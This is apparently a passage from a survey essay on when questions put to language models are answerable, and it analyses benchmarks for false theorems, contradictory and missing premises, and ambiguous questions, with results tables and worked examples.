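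The puzzles allowed firmer checks. To make an impossible maze, a program placed an obstacle at a junction that every route passed through, then searched the maze to confirm that no route remained. In Game24, where the player combines given numbers to make 24, a program tried every possible expression.

A blocked maze does not quite fit Peng and colleagues' description of unsolvable problems as having inherent contradictions, because the layout of its walls is consistent and establishes that there is no route. The puzzle is unsolvable because the instruction to find a route presupposes that one exists. It resembles the question about Einstein's chemistry prize, with E and K both empty. The reply "there is no route" corrects the presupposition, and it is also the single correct answer to a different question, whether the maze has a route.

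### Proofs of false statements

A request to prove a false theorem has zero supported answers because no proof exists, but the question of whether the theorem is true has exactly one, which is no. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) chose false theorems for this reason. They object that earlier tests relied on ambiguous or contradictory problems, and they wanted well-posed statements that a model could show to be false.

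The dataset started with more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A language model wrote a false but plausible version of each, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist revised or discarded the results, leaving 504. One original problem is to find the difference between the greatest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with six given corners. The altered version is to prove that the difference is 40, which is false.

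Petrov and colleagues sorted the replies into four types. The best replies show that the statement is false and recover the original. Some recover the original without disproving the false version, and others point out the falsehood without recovering the original. The worst replies offer a proof of the false statement. GPT-5, the best of the ten models they tested, offered such a proof in 29.0% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70.2%.

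On problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it could not. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first lowered its overall rate by 34.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement on this test came from models proving the true statement without telling the user that they had changed it. The proof is sound, but a user who does not compare the two statements may still believe the false one.

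### Counting consistent subsets

A contradictory context can still contain useful information. If one note says that Janet had 12 eggs and another says 10, the notes still narrow her starting number to two candidates. *FLOWEDIT* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that problems like this are usually "multiply solvable" rather than unsolvable, and that a model should give all the solutions.

They divide a problem into its conditions and look for maximal consistent subsets, where restoring any discarded condition would cause a contradiction. Each of these subsets counts as one solution if it fixes a unique answer. Suppose the conditions are that Janet had 12 eggs, that she had 10 eggs and that she ate one. Keeping the first and third conditions leaves her with 11 eggs, and keeping the second and third leaves her with 9. The problem therefore has two solutions, whereas K is empty and E contains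 every number.

In the egg example, we can get the same result by first replacing "she had 12 and she had 10" with the weaker "she had 12 or she had 10". The new context is consistent, and its compatible answers are 9 and 11.

This approach does better than either E or K when the conflict doesn't affect the answer. For example, if someone asks whether Janet has enough eggs left for a three-egg omelette, a sensible person would say yes, because she has enough whether 9 or 11 are left. The definition of answerability makes this question under-specified, because the contradiction leaves K empty and E containing both yes and no.

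To train models to respond in this way, Tang and colleagues made 5,000 problems with one to four solutions each. A language model planned the conflict, wrote the problem and solved each branch separately, and a program then rechecked the arithmetic. In one problem, Sarah buys a water bottle and a backpack. The backpack has two price tags, $40 and $50, and she has heard that the discount is 20% and also that it is 30%. The four combinations give totals of $38.20, $42.52, $45.76 and $51.16.

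The models learned to write an analysis of the conflict, then a separate branch for each set of assumptions and the answer that follows from it. The training also shaped the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers they compute as they read and write. The representation of each set of assumptions had to contain the information that determines its answer. Representations of different sets had to share as little information as possible beyond what was in the analysis and the text already written.

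A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in this way gave exactly the right set of answers on 47% of problems held back from training. The best commercial model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 28% when prompted for every valid interpretation. With partial credit, the scores were 51% and 41%. However, only the Qwen model had been trained on thousands of problems from the same source. Tests on a 3-billion-parameter model suggest that most of the gain comes from training on such problems. Ordinary training on the examples raised its exact matches from 4% to about 34%, and the work on internal representations raised them to 39%.

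Accuracy was surprisingly low on problems with no conflict and a single solution. The trained 4-billion-parameter model got between 27% and 41% of them right, depending on the subject, and GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt got between 19% and 27%. The problems are at school or early college level, and GPT-5 can solve much harder ones, so the wording, the reference answers or the scoring probably caused some of the failures. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method shapes the branches only once a model has begun to write them. It does not directly train the decision whether to branch, which matters most when there is no conflict.

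Some published examples do not fit the definition. In one, Sarah could invest $200, $250 or $300, and the question is how much she will have after two years. These statements do not conflict. She has not chosen an amount, so K has three members and E has none, as in any other problem that leaves something unspecified.

A problem about a warehouse foundation raises a more serious difficulty. The foundation is 20 metres long and 0.6 metres deep, and concrete costs $300 per cubic metre. The architect's plans make it 12 metres wide, but the building code requires at least 15. The dataset lists two costs, $43,200 for 12 metres and $54,000 for 15. The code also permits 16 or 20 metres, so the cost is undetermined if the plans are discarded. By the definition, the problem has only one solution, $43,200, even though the code forbids a foundation 12 metres wide.

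The warehouse example also shows that conflicting conditions may not deserve equal weight. A legal requirement normally overrides a plan, and a user who types two different figures may have meant the second to correct the first. Both figures may also be wrong. If a question gives Janet 12 eggs in one place and 10 in another, she may have had 11.

The solutions also depend on how one divides the text into conditions. If "Janet had 12 eggs and ate one" is a single condition, discarding the 12 also means discarding the fact that she ate one. According to the other note, she then has 10 eggs rather than 9.

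When a question has one or two conflicts, listing the possible solutions can save the user a further exchange, whether or not such a list counts as abstaining. Each independent conflict between two values doubles the number of combinations, so ten conflicts give 1,024. In that case, it would be more helpful to list the ten conflicts and ask the user which figures to trust.

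## Missing premises

When a question lacks a premise, the most useful reply is usually to ask for it, which requires the model to work out which fact is missing. In QuestBench, Li and colleagues test this ability with problems where one more fact would determine the answer. Their formal description of these problems also gives a way to measure how much is missing and how hard it is to find.

### Sufficient sets

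Li and colleagues describe a problem by its variables, the values each can take (its domain), the constraints relating them, the values already known, and the target variable. In the egg problem, the variables are x₀ (the eggs Janet had), x₁ (the eggs she ate) and the target y (the eggs she has now), and their domains are the whole numbers. The only constraint is y = x₀ − x₁ and the only known value is x₁ = 1, so y cannot be determined.

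A sufficient set is a set of variables whose values would determine the target. Here {x₀} is sufficient because subtracting 1 from x₀ gives the target, but {x₁} is not, because the problem already gives x₁ and y is still undetermined. Taken literally, the definition also admits {y}, since the target y is itself one of the variables. Every under-specified problem would then have a sufficient set with one member, so the definition works only if it excludes the target. Li and colleagues exclude it from the choices they offer for this example.

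A problem is 1-sufficient if its smallest sufficient set has one member, as here. If the problem also omitted the number of eggs Janet ate, the smallest sufficient set would be {x₀, x₁} and the model would have to ask twice. Li and colleagues argue that a problem with k missing values always becomes 1-sufficient after k − 1 questions, so accuracy on 1-sufficient problems is an upper limit on accuracy for problems with more missing values. But the number of questions needed can depend on the answers. If Janet sold an unknown number of eggs at an unknown price, two values are missing, but if the model first learns that she sold none, her earnings are zero whatever the price.

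One measure of difficulty is how many guesses someone choosing at random would need. For the egg problem, the choices are to ask for x₀, to ask for x₁ or to ask nothing. Only the first is right. Someone who tries the choices in random order is equally likely to reach it on the first, second or third guess, so the average is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. The general formula is

(|X| + 1)/(s + 1)

where |X| is the number of variables and s is the number that would each settle the target alone. Li and colleagues leave the derivation as an exercise, but it is short. In a random order, the s right variables divide the |X| − s wrong ones into s + 1 stretches of equal average length. On average, (|X| − s)/(s + 1) wrong guesses therefore come before the first right one, and adding 1 for the right guess gives the formula. The egg problem has three variables, one of them sufficient, so the result is again (3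 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2.

James's sprints can be described the same way. If he runs n sprints of d metres in each session and trains t times a week, his weekly distance is y = n × t × d. With n = 3, t = 3 and d = 60, that is 540 metres. If the sprint length is missing, the constraint gives only y = 9d, and {d} is the smallest sufficient set. There are now four variables, so random guessing takes 2.5 attempts on average.

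### QuestBench's tasks and results

One of QuestBench's four sets of tasks consists of 1,150 logic tasks about an imaginary person called Alice. A model receives some facts about her and rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and must pick the further fact that would settle whether she is, for example, pleasant. Li and colleagues made these tasks with a program that searched backwards from the conclusion for sets of facts that would make Alice pleasant and sets that would make her not pleasant. When two opposing sets differed on a single fact, the researchers withheld that fact.

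The 7,500 planning tasks involve a robot that stacks blocks. The target is the shortest sequence of moves to a goal, such as putting block b on block a. If the model does not know whether block d is on top of b, it should ask, because the robot would have to lift d off first if it were there. If the missing facts don't change the shortest plan, the right choice is "No questions needed". The target has to be the *shortest* plan because some plan reaches the goal from every starting position.

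The other two sets are school mathematics problems. Li and colleagues tested models on 288 written in words and 151 written in equations. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which a model chose a correct question when the prompt contained no examples and no instruction to reason step by step.

| Model or method | Logic | Planning | Mathematics in equations | Mathematics in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
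| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.1 | 19.8 | 48.3 | 77.8 |
| Breadth-first search, depth 10 | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

Li and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and three small Gemma 2 models. The best models scored over 80% on school mathematics, but none reached 50% on logic or planning, even with step-by-step reasoning or four worked examples. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning still helped greatly in some cases, raising Gemini 1.5 Pro from 48% to 97% on the equations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 8% to 34% on planning.

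The last row shows that ordinary breadth-first search, which tries shorter chains of inference before longer ones, can solve nearly all the tasks. The mathematics problems need chains of about two steps on average, compared with four for logic and seven for planning, and they have far fewer variables. Li and colleagues suspect that these differences, along with developers' efforts to train models on school mathematics, explain much of the gap. They ran the tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are for an older generation of models.

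A model might also choose the wrong question because it can't do the underlying reasoning. To check, Li and colleagues restored the missing facts one at a time and kept only the tasks where a model could solve at least one completed version. GPT-4o passed on all 1,150 logic tasks but chose the right question on only 27% of them. This check is lenient because a completed logic task has a yes-or-no answer, so one lucky guess is enough to pass. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, passed on 1,101 logic tasks despite choosing the right question about once in a thousand.

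A plan is harder to guess. On the 2,275 planning tasks that GPT-4o could solve when they were complete, it chose the right question 33% of the time, compared with 24% on the whole set. Weak planning therefore explains some of its errors, but not most of them.

Noticing that a fact is missing is also different from knowing which fact it is. Li and colleagues separately asked models to solve a problem if it was complete and to reply "not sure" if a fact was missing. Models that did this well on a given problem were only slightly more likely to choose the right question about it in the main test. The rank correlations ranged from 0.09 for logic to 0.29 for the equations, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

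### Making questions with a premise missing

QuestBench gives models a list of questions to choose from. Most other researchers let the model reply freely, and they need questions they know are under-specified.

Fan and colleagues created questions with missing premises by generating formulas, pairing stories with mismatched questions, and removing essential premises from problems. A program built the 50 formulas from numbers, Latin letters and Greek letters, nesting operations up to three deep. Every formula had to contain at least one letter without a value, not counting letters that stand for familiar constants. People had to select or check all the word problems. Fan and colleagues report abstention rates for their 58 competition problems that are all multiples of 1/52, so they seem to have scored only 52 of them.

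Making such problems by hand is slow, and training a model takes thousands of them. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) therefore had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems from a collection of about 40,000. They call the result Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). The model could choose among five kinds of edit, shown here with examples from its instructions.

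| Kind of edit | Original problem and answer | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting key information | Parents pledge $10 for the first kilometre of a 5-kilometre race and double the amount for each further kilometre. How much will they donate? ($310) | The race has no stated length |
| Making key information vague | Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones. How many has she in all? (30) | She has "more than 20" white pebbles |
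| Adding an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes. How many does it make in 8 hours? (480) | It makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Asking about an unrelated object | Brittany, Alex and Jamy share 600 marbles in the ratio 3:5:7. Brittany gives Alex half of hers. How many has Alex? (260) | How many has Johnson? |
| Deleting the question | Jennifer will be 30 in ten years, when her sister will be three times as old. How old is the sister now? (80) | "How?" |

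In QuestBench's terms, the first two edits each remove a known value, and the second replaces it with a range. The third produces constraints that no realistic situation satisfies. The fourth sets a target that appears in no constraint. The fifth removes the target, so there is no set of possible answers to count.

Song and colleagues took the five kinds from *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset, UMWP, has 2,600 answerable problems and 2,600 that human annotators made unanswerable. The annotators deleted key information in only 32% of the unanswerable problems and made it vague in 49%, often with the word "some". *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar mixture in the smaller Unreasonable Math Problem benchmark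 (UMP), which pairs 150 grade-school problems with altered versions that GPT-4 drafted. Its five categories are missing information, impossible situations, false assumptions, misused units and contradictions.

### Checking the labels

An edited problem is useful only if its label is right. The label is wrong if the removed premise was redundant or if a reader can restore it. Even when the label is right, the test is too easy if the edit leaves an oddity that a model can spot without reasoning. Researchers guard against these faults in different ways.

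| Questions | Who or what makes the edit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, word problems | Random deletion or shuffling, or the researchers | People discard problems that a reader can still solve |
| QuestBench, logic and planning | A program | The program confirms that the withheld fact, and nothing already given, settles the target |
| QuestBench, mathematics | Paid annotators | Annotators solve the original first, and a program confirms that their equations give its answer |
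| UMWP | Two annotators | Three volunteers must all call the problem unanswerable |
| SUM | o3-mini | The model tries to solve its own edit; people verify the 246 test problems |
| UMP | GPT-4 | A program discards versions too unlike the original; the researchers then review and rewrite |

Automatic editing produces some wrong labels. Two of SUM's authors examined 300 random edits and found that o3-mini had made a sound unanswerable problem in 87% of cases, and GPT-4o in 67%. Most of GPT-4o's failures were problems that were still answerable or were broken in a trivial way. Song and colleagues used o3-mini to make the training problems, so perhaps one in eight of those is faulty. The two reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

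It is easy to see why they disagreed. In one SUM problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the question is which number is gone. The answer is 7. The edited version leaves out that the list begins with 1. Since 35 7/17 is 602/17, the count of remaining numbers must be a multiple of 17, and trying each multiple leaves four possibilities:

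- The list runs from 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7.
- The list runs from 10 to 61, and the erased number is 40.
- The list runs from 18 to 52, and the erased number is 21.
- The list runs from 27 to 44, and the erased number is 37.

The question is therefore under-specified, as labeled, but a reviewer has to do the algebra to confirm this. Song and colleagues present an "I don't know" reply from one of their trained models as a success, although the reply's stated reason, that infinitely many combinations fit, is false.

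*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by also scoring the model's reason against a short explanation from GPT-4o. On SUM, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B abstained on 54% of unanswerable problems and gave a correct reason on 48%.

Readers can restore a premise when the edit looks like a mistake. In a UMWP problem, Joshua buys 25 oranges for $12.50 and sells each one for 60 cents, and the question is how much profit he makes on each apple. Most people would assume that "apple" should be "orange" and answer 10 cents. In a SUM problem, the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15, and the question is "What is the previous angle?" If that means the angle just mentioned, the answer is 22.5 degrees.

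Whether a reader can restore a premise also depends on which one is missing. Suppose the sprint problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints and asks how far he runs in a week, but omits that he trains three times a week. Many readers would assume that he trains once and answer 180 metres. Few would assume a sprint length so readily, so deleting the length makes a safer test question. Random deletion does not distinguish between the two premises, which is one reason Fan and colleagues needed human reviewers.

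Models can fill in missing premises even when the question is only a formula, such as Fan and colleagues' ((γ)) + Ξ. Gemini 1.5 took γ to be the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, but abstained because it found no standard value for Ξ. A reasoning model called s1.1 read both letters as Greek numerals and answered 3 + 60 = 63. The "unanswerable" label is still right, since nothing in the question suggests numerals, but it depends entirely on Ξ having no standard value.

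Models may also fill in a missing premise from memory, because many edited problems are variations on published ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model calculating the saving on an appliance advertised on television included a $9.99 shipping charge that the question never mentions. The model may have invented the charge or partly reproduced it from the original problem. Checking that a person cannot solve the edited version does not rule out memorization.

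To keep edits from being too obvious, Song and colleagues told o3-mini to avoid words such as "unknown", "unspecified" and "missing". GPT-4's first drafts for Ma and colleagues included phrases like "-3 people" and "x apples", which they rewrote by hand so that each problem looked reasonable on the surface. Their similarity filter would not have been enough, because a problem containing "-3 people" can otherwise match the original word for word.

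The mismatches between story and question in Fan and colleagues' problems are deliberately obvious. GPT-4o abstained on 96% of these problems but on only 47% of the grade-school problems with a number removed. The vague problems in UMWP have a subtler weakness. If "some" appears mostly in unanswerable problems, a model can learn to abstain whenever it sees the word, even when the vague quantity doesn't affect the answer. QuestBench's multiple-choice format partly guards against such shortcuts, because a model can't work out which fact to ask for just by noticing that a problem looks odd.

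The label on the *original* problem can be wrong too. One of SUM's source problems asks for an appropriate number of words for Julie's speech, which must last between 30 and 45 minutes at 150 words a minute. Any number from 4,500 to 6,750 is correct, so the version labelled answerable has 2,251 answers. It was probably a multiple-choice question whose options are now missing. A model that pointed out that there is no single answer would lose a mark for over-abstention.

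QuestBench's annotators found similar faults because they had to solve each original problem before editing it. One problem asks how many points Aries is sure to get on a 60-question quiz, given the share of easy, average and difficult questions she will answer correctly. The expected answer is presumably 36, which depends on the unstated premise that each question is worth one point. Li and colleagues discarded problems that annotators could not solve because of such faults. According to the instructions, annotators may differ on what is ambiguous, so the remaining labels still reflect some personal judgement.

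Even when the labels are correct, datasets can give the same reply opposite scores. In a UMP problem, half of a class likes blue, a quarter of the remaining pupils like green and the rest like yellow. The question is how many like yellow, but the problem doesn't give the class size. Alibaba's Qwen-Max called the size n and answered 3n/8. For questions without a complete original, Fan and colleagues' instructions count a formula with variables as an answer, so this reply would be a failure to abstain. Sun and colleagues treat such a formula as a sign that the model has noticed the missing value, and would score the reply as a success.

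## Ambiguous questions and questions with many good answers

A question can have several supported answers for three reasons. The context may lack a value, as when the sprint problem omits the length of a sprint. The wording may have several readings, as when someone asks "When did the war end?" after a passage about two wars. Or the question may accept many correct answers, as "Name a prime number" does.

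A model could look up the length of a sprint or ask anyone who knows it, but only the person asking can say which war they meant. Someone who asks for a prime number doesn't need to clarify anything, and "7" is a good reply. The definition of answerability treats all three questions as unanswerable because it considers only how many answers are supported, not why there are several.

### One answer for each reading

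Suppose Janet had 12 eggs, Mary had 10 and each ate one. How many eggs does she have now? If "she" is Janet, the answer is 11, and if "she" is Mary, it is 9. Each reading has exactly one supported answer, but nobody can answer the question without knowing who "she" is. If both women had started with 12 eggs, both readings would give 11 and the ambiguity would not matter.

Counting the answers to each reading separately is better than pooling them. A question is then answerable if every plausible reading has exactly one supported answer and that answer is the same for all of them. Pooling correctly gives two answers in the first case and one in the second, but it can fail when one reading has no entailed answer. Suppose Janet had 12 eggs and Mary had "some". The context entails 11 if "she" is Janet and nothing if "she" is Mary, so the pool of entailed answers contains only 11 and the question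 looks answerable. Pooling compatible answers avoids this mistake, but we can't tell from the pool whether a model should ask who "she" is or how many eggs Mary had.

In QuestBench, Li and colleagues distinguish ambiguous questions, which have several interpretations that each lead to an answer, from underspecified questions, which cannot be solved without more information.

Much of the data on ambiguous questions goes back to 2020, when Min, Michael and colleagues published *AmbigQA*. They took 14,042 Google queries from Natural Questions and paid crowdworkers to find every plausible answer in Wikipedia. When a query had several answers, the workers rewrote it once for each, so that only that answer was correct. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out looks clear but has two answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas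 on 16 November. More than half of the queries in the development and test sets had more than one answer, although earlier researchers had scored systems as if each had only one.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 of the ambiguous queries by type, with some queries in more than one row.

| What is unclear | Share | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 39% | In which season of *Grey's Anatomy* do Meredith and Derek marry? | 5 (informally) or 7 (legally) |
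| A property | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25, or 26 with a bonus episode |
| The person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.) or 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| The type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong Live (the group) or Brooke Ligertwood (its lead singer) |
| The time | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | A different date for each season |
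| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill and Victor Hope |

The question in the last row is not really ambiguous, because its only reading asks for two names, and a complete answer gives both. The singer and her group are both correct answers too, so a reply could mention both without guessing.

Later researchers found more such cases. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, judged 206 of these queries unambiguous that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its listed answers are a peak, a state and a country that all describe the same place. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports that some queries labelled ambiguous have only one answer as worded, and that the annotators reached the others by changing the question. In its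 repaired set of 100 questions, unsupported rewrites are removed, rewrites that still allow several answers are split, and rewrites with the same answer are merged.

Finding all the readings is hard even for people. When two crowdworkers independently answered the same query, their lists of answers agreed with an F1 of only 60.8. *ASQA* (2022), which builds on the same data, reports between 2 and 46 rewrites per ambiguous query.

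### Agreement among sampled answers

A model can be unsure what a question means, or unsure of the answer once the meaning is clear. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, call the first denotational uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. They write the probability of an answer a to a question q as

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) P(d | q),

where the sum runs over the possible meanings d. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to "she" being Janet and makes no mistakes in subtraction. It will then answer 11 with probability 0.6. If it were certain that "she" was Janet but got the subtraction right only 60% of the time, the probability would be the same. In both cases, about six in ten sampled answers would be 11.

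Cole and colleagues used this kind of agreement to decide when a model should abstain. For ambiguous questions, they prompted Google's PaLM to write an interpretation and then answer it. They took its answer with randomness switched off, sampled ten more with some randomness, and counted how many matched the first. The system abstained if too few did.

On the AmbigQA data, PaLM could answer 26% of questions with this method while keeping at least 80% of its answers correct, compared with 17% when using the probability it assigned to its own answer. On unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, the two methods were almost equal, at 45% and 44%. The advantage was larger for Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions, which could answer 53% of the AmbigQA questions with this method and 27% with answer probability.

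In these figures, an answer counts as correct if it fits any of the listed readings, even one the user didn't have in mind. Agreement was also a poor guide to ambiguity. The best method for predicting whether annotators had labelled a question ambiguous was right 58% of the time, but 53% of the questions had that label, so always guessing "ambiguous" would have been right almost as often. Cole and colleagues suggest that nearly all queries may be somewhat ambiguous. For example, people who ask "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually want to know the host country, but fans who live there may want to know the cities.

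The experiments used only PaLM models, which are now several generations old. The method is also inherently weak on questions with many good answers. If someone asks for a title and a model produces ten different good ones, no two answers agree, so the model would abstain.

### Unclear questions in ordinary benchmarks

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, call a question underspecified if nobody can determine a unique interpretation without more context. They count interpretations, whereas Gu and colleagues count answers. For example, the sprint problem has one interpretation but no single answer when the length of the sprints is missing. The question about Janet and Mary has two interpretations but only one answer if both women started with 12 eggs.

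Huang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of underspecified question. Some lack a necessary part, such as the country in "What's the capital?" Some contain a name or word that could refer to different things, such as "the Giants", which could be a football or a baseball team. Others leave the perspective or level of detail open. For example, a question about when the First World War "broke out" could be about its political or military start. The last kind leaves a standard undefined, such as what counts as "best" in a request for the "best" smartwatches. That request may not need clarification, since a model could recommend a few watches and explain its choice.

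To find such questions automatically, Huang and colleagues prompted ten open models to classify questions and chose the best, the small Qwen3-4B. It agreed with existing labels on 71% of 855 questions, about half of them underspecified, and with the labels on 77% of 150 questions that a linguist had checked. They applied it to 3,824 questions from four common benchmarks. It flagged 15.9% of the questions from TriviaQA and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. Natural Questions and HotpotQA fell in between. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on the flagged questions in every benchmark.

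The classifier makes enough mistakes that these shares are only rough estimates. A single error rate cannot correct them, because the rate seems to vary between datasets. If the classifier wrongly flagged 23% of clear questions in every dataset, it would have flagged at least about 23% of TriviaQA, but it flagged a smaller share.

The classifier also seems to flag some clear questions because they are difficult. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier flagged it partly because the cause of death is disputed, but the question's wording is clear. Difficulty may therefore explain some of the lower scores on flagged questions. Huang and colleagues also removed the passages that accompany some questions, and a question that is unclear alone may be answerable with its passage.

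For a more direct test, they had GPT-4o and Gemini rewrite the flagged questions so that nothing was unclear. They gave the rewriting model the benchmark's answer and the classifier's reasoning, then had the other model answer the new version. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 37.0 to 57.3 on Natural Questions and from 24.4 to 41.6 on FRAMES. Gemini's F1 rose by between 9 and 11 points on three benchmarks but fell by 1.6 on TriviaQA.

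Huang and colleagues describe this as an upper bound, and their examples show why. "Which month of the year came second in the Roman calendar?" became a question about the early calendar in which March came first, which leaves little doubt that the answer is April. The rewrite of another question, about who was King of Siam during the sixth deadliest single-day terrorist attack in American history, names the attack and gives its date, so the model no longer has to work out either.

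Some rewrites changed the question to fit the benchmark's answer. One question asked for the richest club in "the championship". The benchmark's answer is Manchester City, and the rewrite asks about the English Premier League instead. The Championship is the division below the Premier League, so GPT-4o's original answer, Leicester City, may fit the original wording better.

Huang and colleagues checked that the rewrites shared few words with the answers, but the rewrites could still have hinted at the answers in other ways. They also didn't rewrite the clear questions in the same way, which would have shown how much a model gains just from a rewriter that knows the answer. In a similar experiment, *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) also showed the rewriter the answer, but used a judge model to score how much each version gave away and discarded any rewrite that scored higher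 than the original.

### Unanswerable, underspecified and partially answerable

Task 8 of the 2026 SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, treats ambiguity and missing information as separate classes. In this task, a system continues a conversation using passages from a collection of documents. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) calls a question unanswerable if the annotator could find no relevant passage, and underspecified if it lacks a single clear intent. The label "partially answerable", for questions that the passages answer only in part, comes from the earlier *MTRAG* (2025).

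All three classes are under-specified if questions are classified by their number of supported answers. But a good reply to a partially answerable question gives the part that the passages support and says what is missing, while a good reply to an underspecified one helps the user choose between readings. For example, if a user asks about an unnamed fast food chain, Rosenthal and colleagues want the model to mention a few chains and ask which one the user means, and would not accept "I don't know".

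One part of IBM's *MTRAGEval* competition (SemEval-2026 Task 8) gave systems the passages and scored their replies to 507 questions: 285 answerable, 97 unanswerable, 78 underspecified and 47 partially answerable. The organisers withheld these labels from the teams. In the winning system, described in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote replies and a judge model chose the one most faithful to the passages.

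They also report how six of the models did on their own. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine similarity to a reference reply with faithfulness to the passages. Five of the six had their lowest reported score on underspecified questions. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 0.77 on answerable questions, 0.62 on partially answerable ones and 0.32 on underspecified ones. The exception was Qwen2.5-32B, which did worse on unanswerable questions. Another Qwen model scored 0.57 on underspecified questions, far above the others.

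The low scores likely have several causes. Underspecified questions came with relevant passages, so a model could choose one reading and answer it faithfully. Rosenthal and colleagues found that models tended to do this even when the prompt told them to say they needed clarification. The winning team's judge made the problem worse because it scored faithfulness and sometimes rated a confident answer above a request for clarification. The team's seven models together scored 0.367 on underspecified questions, slightly below the 0.381 that one of them, GLM-4.6, scored alone with worked examples in its prompt. Another likely cause is that the training data came from *MTRAG*, which has no underspecified class.

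The unanswerable questions were much easier to recognise, because all 97 came without passages. Bondarenko and colleagues had their system reply "I don't have an answer" whenever a question had no passages. They point out that a real search would usually return irrelevant ones. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, since a sensible request for clarification can list different options from the reference reply. All these per-class scores come from one team, and 78 questions is a small sample.

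### Questions that accept many answers

"Name a prime number" has infinitely many supported answers, so under the definition it is under-specified and the model should abstain, which is the wrong response. "Where can I buy a newspaper?" has the same problem if the context lists several shops that sell them. So does "Suggest a title for this story", where many titles would work and none is true or false.

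These questions break the rule that possible answers must be mutually exclusive. If a user asks for a prime number, for example, 2 and 7 are both correct. Groenendijk and Stokhof's complete answers, which made it possible to count the answers to "Who has more than ten eggs?", restore the rule but don't help here, because the complete answer would be an endless list of primes, which the user doesn't want. Linguists call a question "mention-all" if it asks for every correct answer and "mention-some" if one is enough. The newspaper question is normally mention-some.

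Models should abstain on some open questions. "Name an even prime greater than 2" has no correct answer. Other questions leave out information the model needs, as when a user asks where to buy a newspaper without saying where they are, or asks for a title for a story but forgets to attach it. A better definition of answerability has to separate these cases from questions that simply have many good answers.

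### Three possible repairs

One fix is to count the ways a question can be resolved, rather than its answers. This amounts to requiring that the question have at least one answer and that every answer that is correct in some possible situation be correct in all of them. Work on incomplete databases uses the same test, without the requirement of at least one answer, to check whether the "possible" answers are all "certain". "Name a prime number" passes because the same numbers are prime in every situation.

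This test is too strict for mention-some questions. Suppose the question is where to buy a newspaper, and the context states that a kiosk sells them but not whether the bakery does. The question fails the test because the bakery is a possible but uncertain answer, even though "the kiosk" is a good answer either way. A looser test requires only that the context be consistent and that at least one answer be correct in every situation the context allows.

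| Context and question | Answers that may be correct | Answers sure to be correct | Sensible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet had 12 eggs and ate one. How many are left? | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Janet had 10 or 12 eggs and ate one. How many are left? | 9 and 11 | None | Ask how many she had |
| Name a prime number. | 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on | All of these | Any one of these |
| Name an even prime greater than 2. | None | None | There isn't one |
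| The kiosk sells newspapers and the bakery may. Where can I buy one? | The kiosk and the bakery | The kiosk | The kiosk |

The looser test gives the same results as the original count for questions with mutually exclusive answers, one of which must be true. However, applying it requires knowing whether the user wants one answer or all of them. If someone asks which of their medicines contain paracetamol, a reply that names one and omits another could be dangerous. The test also requires a fact about which answers are correct, so it doesn't work for titles, which are a matter of taste.

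Lee and colleagues propose a related fix, which is to call a question ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia. "How should I organize my desk?" is not ambiguous, because different pieces of advice are compatible.

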